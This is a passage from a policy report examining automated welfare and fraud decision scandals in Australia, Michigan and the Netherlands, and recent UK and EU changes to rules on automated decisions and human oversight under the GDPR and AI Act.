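2. It compared this average with the income the person had declared each fortnight.
3. If the average suggested an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income.
4. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, it assumed that they had earned the average in every fortnight.
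5. It recalculated the benefit on that assumption and sent a demand for the difference.

The department then deducted the money from later benefits, took it from tax refunds or recovered it from bank accounts.

The fourth step was flawed because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it and loses 50 cents for each further dollar, so the benefit stops when earnings reach A$1,100. Three people each earn A$20,800 in a year, an average of A$800 a fortnight, and all declare their income correctly.

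| Work during the year | Benefit correctly paid | Benefit due according to the average | Invented debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$800 every fortnight, on benefit all year | A$3,900 | A$3,900 | A$0 |
| A$1,600 every second fortnight, on benefit all year | A$6,500 | A$3,900 | A$2,600 |
| A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then on benefit with no work | A$6,500 | A$1,950 | A$4,550 |

The third person stopped working in December but stayed on the employer's books until June, so the tax record covered the whole year. She received A$500 in each of 13 fortnights. The system assumed she had earned A$800 in each of them and was entitled to only A$150. With a 10% recovery fee, the department would bill her A$5,005, although it had never overpaid her.

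In this example, averaging gives the right answer if someone claims all year and always earns between A$100 and A$1,100, because the benefit then falls at a constant rate as earnings rise. It fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to claim. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, adds that students are especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

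People could defeat the demand with payslips or bank statements, but the system covered years as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Murphy notes that many had great difficulty finding documents from years earlier.

Australia's federal government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* gives a higher figure of 526,000 people who received debt notices, but does not separate out the debts based on averages.

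A court declared in 2021 that a debt raised under Robodebt was invalid if the department had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The declaration does not mention human involvement, so a debt would have been equally invalid if a clerk had done the same calculation by hand.

### How Robodebt was stopped

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 avoided the problem by leaving out the word "averaging" and falsely stating that the method of assessing income would not change.

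Recipients who appealed often won. By the end of May 2017, a federal tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The department neither followed these rulings nor appealed to a court that would settle the question, and it went on sending demands to people who had not appealed.

The Robodebt system calculated that Deanna Amato owed A$2,754, but it sent its letters to an old address. InnovationAus reports that she learned of the debt only when the government took her whole A$1,709 tax refund. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a test case on her behalf. In September 2019, with a hearing approaching, Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, cancelled her debt. Her lawyers continued the case because cancelling her debt would not help anyone else.

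In November, a week before the court's ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019). On 27 November it conceded that Amato's debt, the penalty fee and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful. Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) explains that the Federal Court made its orders with both parties' agreement. The government therefore never had to defend averaging at a full hearing.

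### What the victims received

In 2020 the government withdrew the debts based on averages and promised to return the A$751 million. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in June (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). He had approved the scheme's development in 2015 as minister for social services.

The class action, named after Katherine Prygodicz, was then mainly about interest on the money the government had held. The government settled for A$112 million, including A$8.4 million in legal costs. About 394,000 people were to share the rest, roughly A$260 each. Murphy approved the settlement partly because he had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

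That evidence emerged later, through the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel documents and testimony that ran from August 2022 to July 2023. It published thousands of documents, many of which the government had not produced in the class action. Two members of the class used them to seek an appeal against the settlement. They argued that officials had committed *misfeasance in public office*, which requires proof that an official knew or did not care that an act was both unlawful and likely to harm someone.

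The government agreed to a second Robodebt settlement in 2025. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called it the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Under Beach's 2026 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government pays A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier A$112 million, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

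Robodebt victims can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for most people from whom the government wrongly took money. People who never paid, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they paid, receive A$1,000 if they can show the demand harmed them. An individual assessment can bring up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, and aggravated damages have no cap. Relatives can also claim if they became mentally ill after a death to which a Robodebt contributed.

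According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments should finish by March 2027 and the individual ones should begin in mid-2028. Only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can receive anything, and any leftover compensation goes back to the government. The 2021 scheme was better in this respect because it paid eligible people directly if the government had their bank details. Compulsory registration has the same weakness as the original letters, since people who moved house or stopped opening government mail will again miss the deadline.

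### Officials and legislation in Australia

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which first declined to investigate, according to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"*. It later did investigate, and NACC (2026), published on 11 March, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials who were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either to prosecutors, because key admissions made during the inquiry are not admissible in a criminal trial. It made no finding of corruption against Morrison.

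A separate taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a body to audit automated systems and a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published business rules. It also recommended that the department not collect a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows this, and that the government restore the six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, which Parliament had repealed in 2016. That limit would have protected people in the oldest cases, who were least likely to have kept their payslips.

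The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). By 5 November 2026 it had not announced when a draft would appear, according to a Vietnamese news report, Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

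Other Australian legislation has meanwhile moved towards automation. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including discretionary decisions. Santow and Sacher (2026), one of them a former human rights commissioner, find it baffling that the government would allow this with so few safeguards after Robodebt.

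Aged care assessors have to use a tool that sets a person's level of funding from the data the assessors enter. They cannot override the result, so they lack the authority that meaningful human involvement requires. The department received 834 requests for internal review of its decisions. The Senate passed a bill to let professional judgment prevail, but the lower house had not passed it as of July.

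Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that takes the opposite approach to the NDIS bill. It would bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, and would require risk assessments and explanations, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also carry out the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government is developing its own framework, so it is unlikely to support the bill, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

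Terry Carney, who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member in 2017, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes. His argument fits the history. The officials who designed the scheme knew of legal advice against it, and individual appeals helped the people who made them but did not stop the scheme for anyone else.

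### MiDAS: fraud findings from silence

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency used it to accuse claimants of fraud, whereas Robodebt notices claimed overpayment. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and, when they differed, sent a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. The agency often posted the questionnaire to an online account that people had no reason to open once they had found work. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without anyone at the agency looking at the case. As in Robodebt, it could also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, which produces false mismatches.

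The penalty was four times the overpayment. A claimant accused of obtaining US$1,000 by fraud therefore owed US$5,000, plus interest of 12% a year, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The main legal defect in MiDAS was the lack of evidence of intent, rather than the averaging. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records shows at most that one of them is wrong. Someone who never saw a questionnaire has not admitted anything by failing to answer it. Claimants also argued that the agency denied them due process by taking their money without adequate notice or a chance to reply.

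The agency first reviewed 22,427 fully automated fraud findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (93%). Robert Charette's 2018 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports the results of a wider review.

| Type of case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

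Cases that involved staff had half the error rate, but staff did not necessarily catch half the errors, since the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. The process with staff also wrongly accused 44 of every 100 people, which is indefensible for a charge of fraud. The second row is the most useful result for anyone drafting a human-decision rule, because all 22,589 of these findings would have satisfied a rule that required only "some human involvement".

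### MiDAS in court

Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued state officials in federal court in April 2015 (*Zynda v. Arwood*). The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. Under a settlement in early 2017, it agreed to review past findings, suspend collection during the review and have staff decide whether a claimant had committed fraud. It refunded about US$21 million.

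Refunds did not compensate people who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes in the meantime, so some claimants sued for damages. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeal court considered claims against agency officials and the private companies that had helped build and run the system. It refused to dismiss the due process claim against the officials, holding that the right to notice and a hearing was clearly established. The decision let the case proceed but did not award damages.

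People suing the state itself faced two obstacles, and Michigan's supreme court removed both in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The first was a six-month deadline. Grant Bauserman received a fraud notice in December 2014, lost his tax refund in June 2015 and sued in September. He would have been three months late if the period ran from the notice, but the court held in 2019 that it ran from the day the state took his money, so he was in time.

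The second obstacle was that no statute allowed people to claim damages from the state for a breach of its constitution. In 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that courts could award damages for this violation of due process. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to about 3,000 people, an average of less than US$7,000 each before legal costs. A judge gave final approval in early 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

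Legislators had changed the law by then. The agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a mismatch in a claimant's income. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently whether the claimant acted intentionally. Amendments signed in December 2017 also cut the penalty to the amount of the overpayment for a first offence and one and a half times that amount for later ones. The word "independently" matters most because it could exclude the weak human involvement in the second row of the table. But the statute sets no test of independence, so logs or planted errors would be needed to show whether an employee decided independently.

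### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance and must be able to show afterwards what they paid. From 2013 the tax office's benefits department scored applications with a self-learning risk model and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials had the file and the authority to decide, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no explanation of why the model had given a parent a high score.

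Fraud teams also treated whole groups as suspects. In 2014 the tax office stopped benefits for about 300 parents because they used the same childcare agency in Eindhoven. Parents who sent in documents often heard only that something was missing.

The all-or-nothing recovery rule then turned small faults into large debts. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid €8,000 in advance. If the parent could prove paying only €1,900 of the remaining €2,000, the tax office reclaimed the entire €8,000. Under a proportional rule, the parent would have kept €7,920, which is 80% of the €9,900 in proven costs, and repaid €80. The office could also label a parent's fault as intentional or grossly negligent, which ruled out an affordable repayment plan.

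The administrative division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this practice for years because it read the law as leaving the office no choice. The national ombudsman criticised the handling of the Eindhoven case in 2017 and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, had given similar advice that March, but her superiors did not act on it. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions.

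On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed itself and held that the office could reduce the amount it reclaimed in proportion to the fault. Parliament had not changed the relevant wording, so officials had always had this discretion, although they and the courts had believed otherwise.

The parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") concluded in December 2020 that the legislature, the government and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, and his party won the election two months later.

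The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines went to the treasury rather than to the parents, though together they would have covered the standard compensation for 215 families.

The government announced this standard compensation of €30,000 per parent in December 2020. Parents with higher losses can claim more, and a 2022 law also covers debts, children and former partners. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many waited years for a full assessment because caseworkers had to reconstruct old files one by one. The flat payment was sensible because it let the state pay most people before working out exactly what it owed them.

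Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020. The government set up a public register of algorithms in 2022 and gave the data protection authority a new unit to coordinate algorithm supervision. A plan to replace the benefit with direct payments to childcare providers would remove the cause of most of the disputes, but successive governments have postponed it.

### The SyRI judgment

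Another Dutch system, *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), combined data from tax, benefits, housing and other agencies to flag people in particular neighbourhoods as likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. Agencies could then decide whom to investigate, but the system never got as far as issuing penalties. The Dutch human rights organisation NJCM and several other groups sued.

On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life. The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check how the system flagged people or whether it discriminated. The court accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the interference with privacy. The state did not appeal, and the system ended.

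The court did not decide whether a SyRI flag was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the secrecy was enough to defeat the law. This route also meant that the challengers did not have to find someone the system had wrongly penalised. A similar action against the childcare risk model in 2013 could have exposed its use of nationality before thousands of parents lost their benefits, but the public did not know that the model existed.

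### Whether a human-decision rule would have helped

No rule requiring a human decision protected people from Robodebt. Australian social security law allows computer programs to make decisions on the responsible official's behalf, and the earlier manual reviews were only a practice that the department could drop. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

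A rule requiring an officer to approve each debt would have helped only if the officer also needed evidence of what the person had earned each fortnight. In Robodebt's early phase, staff handled cases by hand but still used income averages when payslips did not arrive. If an officer had spent an hour checking the evidence for each of the 433,000 people, at A$100 an hour, the checks would have cost about A$43 million. The two class action settlements together cost up to A$660 million. But the checks would also have eliminated most of the savings the government expected and wanted, because they would have shown that many of the debts did not exist.

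Michigan had no express state rule either. In October 2015, two months after the Michigan agency had stopped its automated decisions, the US Department of Labor told states that they must verify computer matches independently before acting on them. Requiring an employee to find evidence of intent would have prevented most of the false accusations. The 44% error rate suggests that a weaker rule would have failed.

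Dutch law already restricted solely automated decisions, and officials appear to have complied, because they made the decisions themselves. More human involvement of the same kind would have changed nothing. The officials who reclaimed €8,000 over a missing €100 were applying the rule as the highest court understood it, and they would have scored well on a planted-error test. A duty to tell officials and parents why the software had selected a parent's case would have helped, as would a clear power to depart from the recovery rule when the result was disproportionate. That power serves the purpose of keeping someone in the process who can refuse, and officials who use it need protection. Palmen's ignored memo suggests that this protection must include someone outside the department who has to respond.

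### How long the victims waited

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrongful penalties | July 2015 | October 2013 | 2014, in the Eindhoven case |
| Halt | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |
| Time to halt | 4 years 4 months | 1 year 10 months | About 5½ years |
| First money back | 2020 | By 2017 | December 2019, for the Eindhoven parents |
| Compensation beyond refunds | 2022, then from October 2026 | 2024 | From 2019 for the first parents, from 2021 for most others |
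| Longest wait | Individual payments expected to begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the first penalties | More than 10 years | Some parents were still waiting in 2025 |

The Dutch government's compensation scheme covers recoveries as far back as 2005, so some parents waited much longer than the Eindhoven group.

The harder it was for outsiders to show that an agency was wrong, the longer its practice lasted. Michigan's agency stopped four months after a lawsuit, and its own review later confirmed that the system was wrong. Robodebt was unlawful from the first day, but the department avoided a binding ruling by not appealing tribunal decisions and by cancelling Amato's debt before the hearing. Dutch parents had the hardest task because the decisions looked individual and lawful, so they had to persuade the highest court to change its position.

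Tribunal members in Australia identified the problem early, but each of their decisions applied to only one person. The lower-level tribunal rulings were also unpublished, so recipients could not cite them. A statute can make such rulings apply to everyone affected: "If a court or tribunal finds a method of calculating penalties unlawful, the agency must appeal within 60 days or stop collecting every penalty calculated that way. If the finding stands, the agency must cancel those penalties and refund the money with interest, whether or not the person applies." The statute should also bar the agency from ending a case by cancelling the applicant's penalty while it keeps collecting the same kind of penalty from others.

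This duty would have forced a decision on Robodebt in 2017 at the latest, more than two years before the government conceded. But one eccentric ruling could halt a lawful programme for as long as an appeal lasts. To limit that risk, the drafter could let the agency keep sending notices during an appeal but bar it from collecting payment. The duty would not have helped the Dutch parents before 2019, because the court that could have started the 60 days had upheld the rule.

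## Loosening the rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union since 2024

The UK has loosened its rules on automated decisions, whereas Michigan tightened its own after the MiDAS scandal by requiring an employee to decide whether a claimant had committed fraud. Since 5 February 2026, section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let organisations make most significant decisions by software alone if they give the person affected certain safeguards. The European Union has not gone as far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 of the GDPR, but the member states have resisted. A separate EU law has postponed the AI Act's requirements on human oversight.

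### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. Its original Article 22, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, had the same three exceptions as the EU's. Section 80 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D.

| | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Prohibited unless a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent justifies them | Allowed with safeguards |
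| The same decisions using sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest | Only with explicit consent covering all the data used, or where a contract or law justifies the decision and it serves a substantial public interest |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision | The same three, plus information about the decision |
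| Who can change what counts as human involvement | Parliament, by a new Act | A minister, by regulations that both houses approve |

Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". She adds that the new articles are not retroactive, so someone fined by software in January 2026 can still argue that the old prohibition applied. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, this change and the looser rules on reusing data are together the most important departure from EU data protection law since Brexit.

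An organisation still needs a general legal ground for using the data. It cannot automate a significant decision if that ground is a "recognised legitimate interest", which the same Act created for purposes such as preventing crime. Organisations relying on this ground do not have to weigh their interests against the individual's, as they usually would, so Parliament did not let them skip the human decision as well.

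Article 22D, in the last row of the table, may matter most in the long run. It lets the Secretary of State declare that a specified kind of case does, or does not, include meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use it to require that every reviewer open the file. They could also declare that an officer who confirms notices in batches is meaningfully involved, which would put those decisions entirely outside the safeguards. Both houses of Parliament must approve such regulations but cannot amend them.

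### A benefit cut under the old and new law

Suppose a benefits agency's software cuts a claimant's payment by £100 because the appointment system shows that she missed an interview. She was in hospital at the time, and no official looks at the case before the cut.

Under the old law, as with the EU city fine, the agency could automate the penalty only if a statute authorised it to. If one did, the Data Protection Act 2018 required the agency to tell the person penalised in writing that the decision was automated, and gave them a month to ask for a human to reconsider it. Without such a statute, the penalty was unlawful even if the person never complained.

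Under the new law, data protection rules no longer require the agency to have such a statute, so she can no longer argue that it should never have let software decide. The agency must tell her about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks for it and let her contest the result. On paper she has slightly more rights than before. But Article 22C itself sets no deadlines and does not delay the cut, so if she is still in hospital when the letter arrives, she goes without the £100 until she can reply.

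The change matters less at the Department for Work and Pensions than elsewhere, because the Social Security Act 1998 already let a computer make benefit decisions and probably counted as an authorising law. A local council gains more if its software imposes penalties under a statute that does not mention computers. A court could still find that the statute requires an officer to make the decision, much as the American judge in the humanities grants case found that Congress had put a particular official in charge.

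Because the Act sets stricter conditions for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, it is easier to automate the penalty if the software ignores the most likely excuse. Software that checked hospital records would avoid this mistake, but the stricter conditions would apply because it would be using health data. They do not apply to software that uses only the calendar. A drafter could avoid this by applying the stricter conditions to any penalty that the claimant could escape by giving a health reason, whatever data the software uses.

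### A police decision under the old and new law

Section 80 also rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 that covers police forces. Suppose police software adds a man's car to a list of vehicles that patrols should stop, because cameras recorded its number plate near three burglaries in the area where he delivers parcels. If patrols stop him four times in a month, that is probably a "similarly significant adverse effect", though one stop might not be.

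The old law let a force take such a decision by software alone only if a law required or authorised it. The force then had to notify the owner, which would have warned him if he was a burglar. The new section 50C lets a force withhold all four safeguards if this is necessary for a listed reason, such as preventing crime or protecting an investigation, public security, national security or other people's rights. The force must also reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with a person meaningfully involved.

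| | Old law | New law, with safeguards | New law, safeguards withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a law have to authorise the automated decision? | Yes | Not unless it uses sensitive data | Not unless it uses sensitive data |
| Does the force tell the owner? | Yes, in writing | Yes | No |
| When does a person review the listing? | If the owner asks within a month | If the owner asks | In every case, after the listing takes effect |
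| Can the owner contest it? | He can ask for a new decision | Yes | Only if he finds out some other way |

The exemption may correct more errors than the safeguards it replaces. Suppose the software lists 1,000 cars, 300 of them wrongly. If the force notifies everyone and a tenth of the wrongly listed owners ask for a review, a perfect reviewer removes 30 cars. If the force notifies nobody but detectives check every listing and catch half the errors, they remove 150. But the owner cannot know whether detectives checked, and the deadline of "as soon as reasonably practicable" could mean a day or several weeks of further stops. Section 50C also does not require the force to tell him once the reason for secrecy has passed.

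A minister can add requirements to the ordinary safeguards by regulation, but this power does not appear to cover the timing of the later reconsideration, so a deadline would probably need another Act. A deadline of about 72 hours would suit a stop list, with a duty to remove the car from the list if nobody has reviewed it by then.

Decisions that use sensitive data, which for the police includes biometric data, still need a law or the person's explicit consent. For example, a force could not let face-matching software alone decide whom to detain unless a law allowed it. This condition is weaker than Article 22B's, because the police do not also have to show a substantial public interest.

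Britain's intelligence services have an even looser test. Their rules used to cover decisions based "solely" on automated processing and now cover those based on "entirely automated" processing. A decision is not entirely automated if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, whether or not the person uses that opportunity. A decision would therefore fall outside the rules if someone on the loop could have cancelled it but never looked at the screen.

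### The Commission's proposal for the EU's Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed two *omnibus* laws, each of which would amend several existing ones. The Digital Omnibus covers the GDPR and other data laws, and the Digital Omnibus on AI covers the AI Act.

The first would rewrite Article 22 to set out when organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a "right" not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain. The main change is that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision.

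This would hardly affect fines and benefit cuts, because the state rarely has a contract with the person it penalises and would still need an authorising law. Lenders, online shops and other businesses would benefit more. In its pending Austrian case, for example, the mail-order company Universal Versand could argue that its automated refusals were necessary even though its employees could have checked them.

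The main objection, from Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi, is that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, the company can make automation necessary simply by building a business that relies on it (Vorniceanu, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*).

The Austrian case supports her argument. The lower courts accepted that human checks were impossible, but only refusals harm customers, so only refusals would need checking. If the software refused one in ten of 60,000 monthly orders, checking 6,000 refusals at two minutes each would take 200 hours a month, the work of fewer than two people. A company that promises instant answers might not want human checks, but they would be possible.

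Supporters of the Commission's proposal can reply that companies need to know which reading is right, and that even Austria's supreme court has been unsure how to read the current text. This is a good reason to clarify Article 22, but not necessarily in the way the Commission proposed. Stating in the article that the automation itself must be necessary would give companies just as much certainty.

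### How the member states dropped the change

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, left out the changes to Article 22 along with several others. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* concluded that the compromise had removed all substance from the Commission's plan for the GDPR. EDRi had objected to the reform itself, whereas its supporters objected to the Council's changes. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council for cutting binding text, expanding the explanatory preamble and leaving more to the regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform.

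The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Society for Computers & Law's detailed summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to Article 22, so the Council has probably kept the current wording. The definitive text is Council document 14756/26, which is linked in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

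Reports disagree about whether Germany supported this position. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on the Austrian privacy group noyb, lists Germany as a supporter. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account is more convincing because he quotes a German ministry spokeswoman who said the text fell short of Germany's ambitions. At least one of the three opposing governments therefore wanted more simplification.

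The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy alone, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The Paypers reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser rules, while centre-left members want to keep the current ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals.

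Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations among Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start only after that. In March 2026 the heads of government called for agreement on simplification measures by the end of the year, a date the data omnibus will miss. Until the talks finish, the change to Article 22 could still be reinstated.

Other parts of the omnibus could weaken Article 22 even if its wording stays the same. The Council wants to make it easier for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests. Rudl reports that people would lose their right of access in such cases. Claimants often depend on access requests to find out that software made a decision, as CK did in the Dun & Bradstreet case. If an agency could easily dismiss a request as excessive, it would be harder to discover that the agency had breached Article 22.

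Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that if an organisation no longer has to document what it did, an individual has less evidence to prove a breach, and a court may have to reconstruct the facts. In a case under Article 22 of the GDPR, the missing record might be the one showing how long a clerk spent on each file.

### The postponement of the AI Act's oversight duties

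The second omnibus moved much faster.

| Step | Digital Omnibus (GDPR and other data laws) | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Council position | 21 October 2026 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament position | Expected in February 2027 | 26 March 2026 |
| Agreement between them | None yet | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote | None yet | 16 June 2026 |
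| In force | Not yet | 27 July 2026 |

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives the dates of the positions, agreement and vote on the AI omnibus. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The two institutions faced a deadline of 2 August 2026, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have started.

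These duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, for systems that the Act lists by use. The list includes many police tools and AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The postponed duties include the AI Act's main rules on human oversight. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, an agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

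Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force during the delay, so a benefits agency in the EU still cannot let software cut payments by itself without an authorising law. The delay matters where an official signs each decision, because Article 14 of the AI Act would have given that official tools for disagreeing with the software. Until December 2027, a claimant who suspects that the official merely signs has to prove that there was no meaningful human involvement, and cannot rely on the AI Act's more detailed duties to do so.

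Postponing the duties may also reduce the number of systems that have to comply early. Under the original Act, a high-risk system that a public authority was already using when the duties began did not have to comply until August 2030, unless its design changed significantly. If the amended Act keeps that date, an agency that installs its software in November 2027 would have almost three years longer to comply than one that installs it in January 2028.

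The case for delay is that the technical standards developers need to show compliance were late, which nobody disputes. Parliament's two lead negotiators also cited delays in the guidelines, the governance arrangements and the procedures for assessing systems, according to the European Outdoor Group, a trade body. The negotiators replaced the Commission's plan, which tied the start of the duties to a later Commission decision, with fixed dates. Developers can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will begin then even if the standards are late again, unless legislators grant another delay.

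The EU's data protection authorities accepted that the AI Act was hard to implement but objected to a blanket delay. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. By the same reasoning, legislators could have postponed the technical duties and kept the original date for Article 26. A developer may need a standard to test whether a system is accurate enough, but a benefits agency can give its staff training, time and permission to disagree with the system without one.

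### The evidence on each side

Supporters of both the British and European reforms argue that the old rules are costly and uncertain, and that software gives people quicker answers. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* (2025) presents the British Act as a business opportunity. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*, the Commission aims to cut companies' administrative burdens by at least 25%, and those of smaller firms by 35%. These targets cover its whole programme, so they do not measure the burden of Article 22. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* adds that British businesses that lobbied for looser rules often did not realise that automated decisions were already legal in some circumstances with human oversight. Some of the burden they complained about may have come from misunderstanding the law.

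The Commission has said that it does not intend to weaken protection. But *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that it proposed the data omnibus without a full impact assessment. Germany, which wanted simpler rules, was among those who asked for such an assessment. The Commission therefore has no estimate of how many more decisions companies would automate, how much money they would save or how many people would be wrongly refused.

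The critics have not measured these things either. Turki describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to the unions, that concludes the omnibus weakens workers' data protection rights. Naranjo, in *The AI Omnibus*, argues that the AI delay puts safeguards against discriminatory AI at risk. Both arguments are about what the new wording permits, and they could be right about that even if few organisations use the extra freedom.

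The critics could make more use of past scandals. Australia sent Deanna Amato's Robodebt letters to an old address, and Michigan treated unanswered questionnaires as evidence of fraud. In both places, a right to ask for human intervention would have done little for people who did not know they had something to contest. These cases count against the British approach in particular, because the new Article 22C relies on people to ask. They are less relevant to the Commission's plan for Article 22, which mostly concerns customers who learn of a refusal at once.

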